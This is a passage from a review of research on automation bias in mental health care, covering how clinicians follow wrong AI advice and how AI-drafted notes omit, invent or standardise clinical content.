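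Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature-based explanation may have been persuasive because it was simple and contained little information. It also consisted of true statements about the patient, which may make a recommendation look tailored without giving the clinician any way to test it. She can at least compare a prescribing rule with the case and disagree with it.

AI-drafted treatment plans tend to contain the same kind of support. The draft for Ms. R. could cite her PHQ-9 score, poor sleep and loss of interest in work, which are all accurate and fit major depression. But these details would not help her therapist notice that an account of her "good patches" is missing.

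### Rejecting advice that is right

Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice, and it can harm patients as much as accepting bad advice. In cases like the OCD vignettes described earlier, clinicians who dismissed the models' answer would often be rejecting a correct one.

Some of this resistance comes from the AI label itself. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, showed 83 psychiatrists and psychiatry residents, most of them at one large Canadian hospital, the records of an invented patient named Jane. For each of four visits, participants read the full clinical note, then a short summary of it and a treatment recommendation. All participants read the same summaries and recommendations, but the researchers told half of them that AI had produced these and the other half that Jane's own psychiatrist had written them.

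Participants rated the summaries 3.48 out of 5 when they believed a psychiatrist had written them and 3.07 when they believed AI had. Correct recommendations scored 3.61 when labeled as a psychiatrist's and 3.13 when labeled as AI's. The label made no significant difference for wrong recommendations, since both groups disliked them.

This preference could be partly reasonable, since Jane's psychiatrist had presumably met her and might have known things that were not in the notes. The preference was also weaker when participants rated whether a summary was accurate or included the important information, which required them to compare it with the full note. Maslej and colleagues suggest that the label mostly affects quick impressions, although this part of their analysis was exploratory.

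In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians compared advice written by GPT-4 with advice that human experts had given in a Swedish newspaper column. They couldn't tell which was which, but gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. They may have assumed that an expert wrote the answers they liked, rather than liking answers because they thought an expert wrote them. Maslej and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning authorship labels at random.

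The Canadian experiment's results on summaries matter more for AI-drafted records. Participants rated bad summaries only 0.65 points below good ones, although one of the bad summaries omitted Jane's side effects and serious stresses in her life. They easily recognized wrong recommendations, such as lowering the dose of a drug that was working, and rated them 1.6 points below right ones. All participants saw the visits in the same order, so this difference may partly reflect the details of those visits. Still, participants judged the summaries just after reading the complete note, which a therapist reviewing a scribe's summary usually doesn't have.

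Maslej and colleagues asked for ratings but did not measure decisions, and the two do not always match. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated wrong advice lower but still made worse choices after seeing it. Clinicians who say they distrust AI may still sign what it wrote.

### Does knowing about AI protect clinicians?

In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were "extremely familiar" with it. This difference could suggest that people who understand these systems are properly skeptical of them.

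The rest of the data doesn't support that conclusion. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians with more familiarity made less accurate choices, felt more confident in them, and rated the recommendations as more useful, even though they hardly used them. This combination is odd, because skeptics would be unlikely to rate advice they had rejected as more useful. The correlations were modest, however, ranging from 0.13 to 0.32 in size.

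Two further figures raise doubts about these answers. Someone who picked one of the 24 rated drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, which is very close to 5%. Also, 96 of the 220 participants (44%) described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning, while only 6 of 74 (8%) chose the top two points on the five-point scale that Maslej and colleagues used. Each participant in the antidepressant study received a $20 gift card, and some may have clicked through quickly, choosing high ratings, though the published figures can't confirm this. If careless answers did dilute the results, both right and wrong advice may have a larger effect on clinicians who are paying attention.

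### Autism referrals and four decisions by trainees

A more recent experiment produced a much more alarming result. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that searches a child's records for behavior matching the DSM-5 criteria for autism. It underlines the relevant sentences, counts how many criteria they meet and suggests whether the child has autism. Unlike the advice about antidepressants, these suggestions came from a working AI system, and the researchers deliberately included cases it got wrong.

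The participants were 21 pediatric clinicians and trainees, not mental health specialists. Each read four real cases, two with the software's help and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation, for a total of 84 decisions. Participants were right 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

According to the abstract, trainees had 0% accuracy when the software was wrong, while clinicians who had finished their medical training had 67%. The detailed results show how little data these percentages rest on:

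| Software's suggestion | Trainees: right decisions | Trained clinicians: right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Right | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The trainees made four decisions in this situation, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to about 60%. For the trained clinicians, the range is roughly 22% to 96%. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in pattern between the groups (p = 0.031), but their test treats the 42 decisions made with the software as independent, even though each clinician made two of them.

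Only two children's cases, "River" and "Obany", had wrong suggestions. In River's case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that River had autism, while the software suggested that River did not. Two of the six participants who saw this case with the software made the right decision, compared with three of the six who saw it without. The other three unaided participants got it wrong even though the text stated the diagnosis. Trained clinicians did better on River with the software's wrong suggestion (two of four correct) than without any suggestion (none of two), but such reversals are common with numbers this small.

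In these results, the evidence that correct advice from the software helps trainees is also weaker than it looks. Trainees made 69% of their decisions correctly when the software was right, compared with 65% when they worked alone.

The confidence ratings are based on more decisions. On a scale from 0 to 2, trainees averaged 0.70 without the software and 1.15 with it. Trained clinicians' ratings barely changed, averaging 1.45 without it and 1.50 with it. Overall, participants were about as confident when the suggestion was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31). The overall rise in confidence fell just short of statistical significance, but it is consistent with the antidepressant experiment, in which confidence also did not help identify errors.

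Trainees are plausibly more vulnerable to bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review covering medicine generally, cites two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Maslej and colleagues, however, found little sign that psychiatrists' years of practice affected how well they told good advice from bad, though few participants were very experienced. The autism study is a further reason to test the idea properly, but it adds little else.

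### Experiments with language models

None of the experiments above measured what clinicians decide after reading an answer written by a language model. Two studies from 2025 measured this in psychiatrists, and performance improved in both.

In *Promises and pitfalls of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis* (Bang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 11 psychiatry residents in Seoul diagnosed 21 published cases and answered 95 multiple-choice questions. They first worked alone, then reconsidered every item on which they had disagreed with GPT-4, with its answer in view. Their diagnostic score, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary diagnoses, rose from 47% to 60%, compared with 63% for GPT-4 alone. Their multiple-choice score rose from 62% to 82%, close to GPT-4's 85%.

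The residents' answers also became more like GPT-4's. Bang and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of answers the two shared by the number of distinct answers either gave. On the multiple-choice questions, this ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.87, so the residents adopted GPT-4's answer on most of the questions where they had disagreed. On the diagnostic cases, it rose only from 0.26 to 0.42.

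GPT-4 gave two mutually exclusive diagnoses, such as major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, in 30% of its answers. The residents did this in 0.9% of their answers before they saw GPT-4's diagnoses and 1.7% afterward, which was not a significant increase. They evidently took some of GPT-4's suggestions without copying its most obvious error.

This is the most encouraging result in the mental health literature, but it has limits. A trained reader can see that two of the diagnoses contradict each other from the diagnoses alone, and the draft for Ms. R. has no such contradiction. The residents had also committed to an answer before seeing GPT-4's, whereas a therapist who opens a finished draft may not have reached a conclusion yet. Bang and colleagues do not report how many right answers the residents changed to wrong ones.

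In *PsychBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 60 psychiatrists, 20 each at junior, intermediate and senior level. The psychiatrists diagnosed patients, listed other conditions to rule out and recommended medication, with and without a language model, and two specialists scored their answers. Junior psychiatrists improved from 22.9 points to 26.3 with the model, almost exactly what the intermediate group scored without it. The intermediate and senior groups improved by 1.6 and 1.2 points, and neither gain was statistically significant.

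Junior psychiatrists got better results with the model and also worked faster, taking 293 seconds per case instead of 536. But the researchers did not separate the cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrists saved time by checking its advice less.

That omission matters because the models made serious mistakes. When Wang and colleagues tested 16 of them on real hospital cases, a third of the errors in medication advice involved a treatment that conflicted with the patient's current condition, often an antidepressant for someone with clear manic or psychotic symptoms. Companies have since replaced these models with much better ones, which should make such errors rarer but may also give clinicians less practice in catching them.

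Average accuracy can improve even when clinicians make many commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a junior psychiatrist is right in 70. If she always follows the model, her accuracy will rise from 70% to 90%. But if she would have been right in seven of the ten cases the model gets wrong, she will now be wrong in those seven. To detect this, researchers need to report separately what clinicians do when the AI is wrong, as Jacobs and colleagues did.

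### From advice to treatment plans

Choosing a drug or a diagnosis is only part of a treatment plan. The experiment closest to treatment planning is very small. Dai, Han and Xu (2026), in *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors*, asked five beginning counselors in China to write case formulations from transcripts of counseling sessions. The formulations covered why the client was vulnerable to the problem, what triggered it, what kept it going and what protected the client from getting worse. They also included counseling goals and an intervention plan, so they contained much of a treatment plan.

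Each counselor wrote a first version alone and then revised it with GPT-4o. Experienced supervisors scored both versions from 1 to 5 without knowing how they had been produced. The revised versions were significantly more comprehensive and coherent, but not significantly better at capturing the complexity of the case or fitting the particular client.

The five counselors used the AI's text in different ways. Two adopted it directly. One of them improved, but the researchers had already selected the outputs that counselor received as the best of several. The other, who used ChatGPT without that help, stopped after a single exchange and produced a worse formulation than the original. Two others kept their own view of the case and added a few points, which made little difference to their scores. The fifth looked for gaps in the first version, revised it thoroughly and did best.

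A study of five counselors is too small to show which approach works best in general, and its significance tests rest on ten ratings, two for each counselor. But one counselor replaced a reasonable formulation of her own with a weaker one, which shows that this can happen.

The counselors also rated the AI's formulations higher than the supervisors did, giving them an average of 4.2 for complexity and 3.8 for specificity, compared with the supervisors' 2.9 and 3.0. The comparison is loose because the two groups did not rate exactly the same texts. Supervisors described the AI's analysis as superficial and formulaic, and said it used too many theories and suggested interventions that did not match them. Beginners may not notice these weaknesses and so may leave them uncorrected.

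No published experiment appears to have given therapists complete AI-drafted treatment plans with known errors and counted how many errors the therapists caught. Newer studies mostly assess the quality of the AI's text. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated the quality of AI-written text for use in online cognitive behavioral therapy. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a review from August 2026, lists ten studies under treatment support, covering simulated therapy sessions, journaling, treatment recommendations for written cases of depression and similar tasks, but not the review of a full plan. Even *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* illustrates automation bias with a randomized trial of physicians.

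A full treatment plan would probably be harder to review than anything in these experiments, because it contains many linked decisions, while an antidepressant recommendation is a single decision that the clinician knows she is being asked to judge. A clinician who corrects only the wording of a goal may feel that she has reviewed the whole plan.

The clinicians in the experiments also had a written account of the case, whereas Ms. R.'s therapist has to check the draft against her memory of the session.

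## Why does reading a draft change the reader's judgment?

Ms. R.'s therapist heard her describe the good patches and so has a fair chance of noticing that the draft leaves them out. The antidepressant experiment and similar studies measured how often mental health clinicians follow wrong advice, but not why they do. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, but nearly all the experiments testing them come from radiology, prescribing and general diagnosis, and a few of the most familiar explanations have hardly been tested.

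### The pull of the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency of a first suggestion to influence later judgment. A therapist who writes her own plan starts with the session and works toward a diagnosis. If she reads a finished draft first, she starts with its diagnosis, such as major depressive disorder, and looks for something wrong with it.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. About half the physicians were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician received wrong advice on two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system and some from an experienced radiologist.

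Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Labeling the advice as AI-produced made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought AI had produced it, but wrong advice misled them just as much.

Some physicians were much more vulnerable to wrong advice than others. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. Some of those who failed would probably have failed without any advice, but the experiment had no unadvised group to show how many. Gaube and colleagues suggest anchoring as an explanation but did not test it directly. They also point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. An AI draft, however,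 tends to arrive before the clinician has reached a view.

Experience helps, though how much is uncertain. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

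| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of each group's drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a right suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings, which may be why they relied on the suggestions.

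Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had nine readers. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience may protect therapists less, since it adds little to the accuracy of clinical judgment in mental health.

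### Looking for evidence that fits

Anchoring leads a clinician to give the first suggestion too much weight. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, confirmation bias then leads her to look for evidence that supports the diagnosis, read ambiguous evidence in its favor and discount evidence against it.

The best evidence here comes from an experiment with psychiatrists that didn't involve AI. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* summarizes the experiment, in which researchers led psychiatrists to an initial diagnosis of depression in a patient who had Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then offered 12 more pieces of information, six pointing to each condition, and asked the psychiatrists which ones they wanted to know more about.

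Only 13% of the psychiatrists searched mainly for evidence of depression, and 30% of them reached the right diagnosis. Of the 43% who searched mainly for evidence against it, 73% were right. The remaining 44% searched equally for both, and 53% of them were right. All the psychiatrists who got the diagnosis wrong also proposed the wrong treatment, antidepressants instead of medication for Alzheimer's.

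These percentages imply that about 41% of the psychiatrists reached a wrong diagnosis and only about a fifth of those had searched one-sidedly. Selective search is therefore a risk for the individual clinician but explains a minority of the errors. The psychiatrists also chose how to search, so those who looked for contrary evidence may already have had doubts.

If Ms. R.'s therapist checks whether the session supports a diagnosis of depression, she will find plenty of evidence that it does, but all of it fits the depressed phase of bipolar II disorder just as well. She would learn more by asking what else could cause the same symptoms, and what Ms. R. would have said if that were the cause.

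### Why a missing symptom is harder to catch

If Ms. R.'s therapist signs the draft unchanged, she will make an omission error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured such errors in 120 Australian medical students, who prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one drug clearly unsafe for that patient. Students missed the unsafe drug 49% of the time without alerts, 8% of the time with correct alerts, and 78% of the time when alerts were on but failed to flag it. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong, and a drug reference was available on the same screen.

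The missing alert may not account for the whole increase, because whenever the system missed the unsafe drug, it also raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students wrongly dropped the safe drug in 64% of these cases, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. Dealing with the false alarm may have distracted them or made them feel they had already found the problem.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a breast screening study with a similar result. Ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

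If Ms. R.'s draft had contained a false statement, such as "patient reports hearing voices", her therapist would probably have noticed, because it would contradict what the therapist remembers. The actual draft leaves out the good patches but doesn't contradict them. To notice the gap, the therapist has to remember them without a prompt, perhaps at the end of a day with five other patients.

To find what the draft omits, the therapist would have to go through what Ms. R. said and ask whether each thing belongs in the record. Checking the draft line by line would not help, because every line about her symptoms is true. Finding something missing would not by itself suggest an error, since any summary leaves out most of the session.

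### The cost of checking

A fifty-minute session might produce a 7,000-word transcript, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Many therapists could write the note themselves in less time. Searching the transcript is quicker, but only for someone who already knows what to look for. A search for "hypomania" would find nothing, because Ms. R. called it "a good patch".

A radiologist can check an AI prompt by looking again at the marked spot, but Sánchez argues that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis independently. This could explain why, in a trial in the same review, physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the physicians couldn't tell when GPT-4 was right, its accuracy was of little use to them. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis,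 and the trial did not measure why access to GPT-4 made so little difference.

The experiment closest to reviewing an AI draft involved short messages to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, as described in PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to an epocrates summary, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately correct the errors.

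Clinicians may be more careful with their own patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer correcting an AI reply than writing one themselves. A clinician can also rewrite half a message for tone and leave a factual error in place.

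The evidence that time pressure causes careless review is weak. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students partway through some cases, and in others gave them 17 facts to consider instead of six. Neither change significantly affected how often students made omission or commission errors. An interruption isn't the same as a deadline, though, and students in an experiment don't have patients waiting. Still, the result suggests that clinicians can miss errors without being rushed.

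### Trained physicians and fluent prose

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

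The trial's main score gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence on both sides and sensible next steps, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Physicians who received recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the physicians who received errors scored 14 percentage points lower on the main score and were 18 points less accurate in naming the single most likely diagnosis.

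Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average loss, or 28 points on the main score. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice.

The trial shows that these physicians were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. Every participant had received the training, so the trial cannot rule out that it helped and that untrained physicians would have done even worse.

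NEJM Clinician warns of a "fluency trap", in which plausible writing hides an error. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, some participants named fluent, plausible answers as a source of bias. But Qazi and colleagues did not test fluency, because both groups read ChatGPT's prose and only its accuracy differed. The warnings collected in *Large language models in emergency medicine education* come from viewpoint and survey papers, and Sánchez found no direct test of the fluency trap.

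Bad advice can mislead people even without fluent prose. The radiologists in the mammography study saw only a suggested category, and the medical students saw short alerts. Treatment plans contain a lot of fluent prose, which may make bad advice more misleading. To test this, researchers would need to give clinicians the same wrong diagnosis in polished paragraphs and in rough notes, then compare how often they accept it.

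### Who is responsible for the draft?

A therapist may read less carefully if she feels the software has already done some of the checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes automation bias as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the psychologist to the system. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

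In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the readers agreed more often when the more experienced one went first, so the second opinion was not fully independent. It found no harm to the service's results. The pattern doesn't show that second readers felt less responsible, because relying on a colleague who is usually right would also produce it.

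Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography study, told Medical Xpress (2023) that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. But feeling accountable may not be enough. Most of the German trainees said that the physician remained responsible for decisions, yet three of them described a case in which the AI's answer had nearly swayed them strongly.

### Failing to learn from what happens next

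A clinician who accepts a bad draft might still discover the mistake later, when the patient doesn't respond as expected. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from outcomes in this way. They recruited physicians online and asked each to treat 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. A supposed AI system had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

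The "highly sensitive" label was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterward, on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. The correct answer was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20).

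The physicians' own decisions had made the classification look accurate. The expected recovery rates in the two groups, counting treated and untreated patients together, were:

highly sensitive: (0.89 × 70%) + (0.11 × 20%) ≈ 65%

low sensitivity: (0.56 × 70%) + (0.44 × 20%) ≈ 48%

More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered because more of them got the drug. A physician could discover this only by comparing treated patients across the two groups.

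That cannot explain the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing. The 118 physicians' patients recovered 70% of the time whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. They may have been reporting how often treated patients got better, since 67.6 is close to 70, but this would not explain why they rated the drug much lower for the other group.

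The physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or the quality of the AI, so it was reasonable for them to trust the labels at first. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. But by the end each physician had seen 60 outcomes, and on average they still believed the labels.

Therapists get much weaker feedback than this. Results arrive over months, and clients often hide it when therapy is going badly. A therapist also cannot see how the same client would have done on a different plan. Vinas and colleagues chose a high recovery rate for the second experiment because earlier research had found that people are more likely to credit a useless treatment when many patients recover anyway. Depressive episodes also often lift without treatment. If Ms. R.'s next good patch arrives in week six, her PHQ-9 score could fall below 10,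 and the therapist would record that the plan had met its goal. No experiment has tested this in therapy, but slower and less complete feedback seems unlikely to make a wrong draft easier to detect.

### How much of this applies to therapy?

These experiments contained far more errors than clinicians are likely to meet in practice. The advice was wrong for half the cases shown to the misled group in Qazi and colleagues' trial, 30% of the test mammograms and a quarter of the chest X-rays. Lower error rates mean less harm, but they also give clinicians less reason to stay alert. Suppose a therapist reviews 25 AI drafts a week, one draft in 50 contains a serious error, and she misses 70% of these errors, roughly the rate in the patient-message study. She will sign a draft with a serious error about every three weeks.

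Clinicians also accept wrong automated advice outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

Most of the experiments used written cases or images, while a therapist knows her patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came a little closer to practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice, sometimes with AI suggestions on the screen. When the AI was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't, but the difference was not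 statistically significant. Much of the agreement was evidently not due to deference, because doctors and AI found the same cases difficult. Overall, the doctors were more accurate with the AI than without it.

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from a trial with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomized 2,069 people at two Chinese hospitals. Some talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who received the chatbot's report with a preliminary diagnosis. The specialists' own notes for these patients did not differ detectably from notes for patients who had not used the chatbot, in diagnosis, treatment plan or any other part the researchers compared.

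This is reassuring, but the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report and then saw the patient themselves. They also wrote their own notes, whereas Ms. R.'s therapist signs the AI's text. A comparison of the notes across whole groups could also easily miss the occasional case where a specialist adopted a wrong suggestion.

In a treatment plan, one wrong diagnosis can shape every goal and intervention that follows, just as a wrong diagnosis led the psychiatrists to prescribe antidepressants for a case of Alzheimer's disease. But a long plan also gives the clinician more chances to notice an error. Ms. R.'s therapist might pass over the diagnosis, reach the referral for an antidepressant, and remember that prescribers ask about periods of high mood before starting one.

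## What happens to the clinical record when AI drafts it?

Once Ms. R.'s therapist signs the draft, its diagnosis becomes part of the record. Her next therapist will read it, her insurer may audit it, and the software may use it to write later notes. Documentation drift can begin with a single omission like hers. To measure drift, researchers have to break it into parts they can count:

| Form of drift | How it arises in drafting | What to count |
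|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | The model fills a heading or a gap with probable text | Sentences that nothing in the recording supports |
| Omissions | The summary drops remarks that are brief or fit no heading | Relevant facts in the recording that the note lacks |
| Standardized wording | The model replaces the patient's words with common clinical phrases | Clinical terms that go beyond what the patient said |
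| Carried-forward errors | The model reads an earlier note or plan and repeats it | Statements that only earlier documents support |
| Plans shaped for insurers | The template calls for goals and named interventions | Goals nobody discussed and interventions nobody used |

Researchers have counted inventions and omissions in mental health notes. They have barely measured the rest.

### Omissions and inventions

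*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reports of six simulated admission interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The interviewer wrote one report as usual, and software built on GPT-4 wrote another from an audio recording. Raters checked both against the recording, item by item. The AI reports missed an average of 33.5 items and the human reports 6.3. The AI reports also contained more unsupported items (13.2 against 7.0), but with only six interviews this difference could be due to chance.

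The software split each transcript into segments of about five minutes, summarized each one, and combined the summaries to fill in the template. That may explain some of the omissions. Ms. R.'s good patches matter mainly because she is also depressed, and a summary of the five minutes she spent talking about work could easily leave them out.

The AI matched the human reports exactly on family history, which consists of plain facts. It did much worse on psychopathology, the description of the patient's mental state. In one interview, the doctor recorded passive death wishes but no suicidal thoughts or plans. The AI report listed suicidality as present and added hallucinations, which the researchers marked as errors. The software was still in development, and newer models would probably do better.

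Therapy notes show a different balance. Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TN-Eval*, compared notes by therapists and language models on the same 50 counseling conversations. Nine other therapists checked the notes against a list of what a good note should include, then checked each sentence against the transcript:

| Author of the notes | Listed items covered | Sentences supported | Overall acceptability (1 to 5) |
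|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 29.5% | 87.0% | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.7% | 68.5% | 3.34 |
| Mistral Large V2 | 38.1% | 71.8% | 3.73 |

The models covered more of the list, but about three in ten of their sentences contained an error, compared with about one in eight of the therapists'. An item counted as covered if it appeared in the note, even if it was false, so an invented goal would have raised the note's completeness score.

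The reviewers still preferred the AI notes. They even rated them higher for faithfulness to the conversation when they gave each note a single overall score (4.68 and 4.90 out of 5, against 4.43 for the therapists' notes). The therapists' notes did better only when the reviewers checked each sentence. Shah and colleagues suspect that fluent writing swayed the overall ratings, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the reviewers knew which notes AI had written. The conversations were also short, with a median of 1,067 words, and the models are now old. Even so, a therapist who reads a draft once before signing is judging it as a whole, as the reviewers did when they missed these errors.

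### Why error rates are hard to compare

The most detailed audit of commercial scribes comes from general medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one consultation, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two products recorded it as given.

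Fox and colleagues used AI models to find possible errors in a sample of notes and then judge which were real. When they changed only the instructions for judging, the share of possible errors counted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a failure, depending on the standard. A clinic therefore can't compare two published error rates unless it knows how strict the reviewers were.

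Omissions were 23.1% of the failures in Fox and colleagues' audit, but 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that AI reviewers are close to chance at noticing what a note leaves out, so 23.1% is probably an undercount. The failures the audit did report are mostly real, since doctors who checked samples of them upheld almost all.

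Reviewers would probably disagree even more about what counts as an omission in therapy notes. Shortening "I haven't slept properly since my mother moved in" to "reports insomnia" could be sensible editing or could leave out the main point, depending on the case.

### The patient's own words

A scribe can also change the meaning of an answer by translating it into clinical language. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just tried a scribe with actors playing patients. One had asked a patient, "could you hear any voices", and the note read "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist considered this a very good translation, but Bokhari and colleagues cautioned that such a phrase can imply that the clinician assessed a symptom she may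 not have asked about.

If Ms. R.'s clinic added a heading for past mania to its template, the model might fill it with "denies history of mania" even though nobody had asked her. That would be worse than leaving the subject out, because the next clinician would think someone had already checked.

The scribe also left out jokes and comforting remarks, such as those a psychiatrist might make to a crying patient, and the psychiatrists approved. Leaving these out may be right for a medication visit, but in therapy, what made the patient cry could be the most important part of the session.

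Rewording also causes errors in the other direction. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* reports that a language model misinterpreted clinical content and attributed statements to the wrong person when it turned psychiatrists' notes into everyday language for patients. The study found no omissions, so rewording can change a note's meaning even when nothing is left out.

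Standardization of the clinical record began before AI. *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care* cites earlier work in which adding the PHQ-9 questionnaire to patients' records was associated with less documentation of depressive symptoms. Clinicians may have felt that the score was enough. Ms. R.'s score of 17 shows how severe her symptoms are, but not that she has stopped answering her friends' messages.

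### How errors pass from one note to the next

Before AI, clinicians often started a note by copying the previous one and updating what had changed. Anything they didn't edit, including mistakes, stayed in the record. This practice produced the "cloned" notes that CMS warned about in 2015.

Copied text is easy to detect because it is identical from visit to visit. But a language model that reads an old note can restate the same mistake in new words each time, making it look like a new observation. A scribe that works only from the new recording has no old text to copy, so it may stop errors that copying would have carried forward.

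The content of an AI-drafted note therefore depends heavily on what the software reads. Talkspace, an online therapy company, has a tool called Smart Notes that drafts notes for its therapists. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (McCrudden, Swirbul et al., 2026) reports that the tool sends the model both the session's content and the existing treatment plan. This helps the model relate each session to the patient's goals, but it also means the model starts from the plan's assumptions every time it drafts a note.

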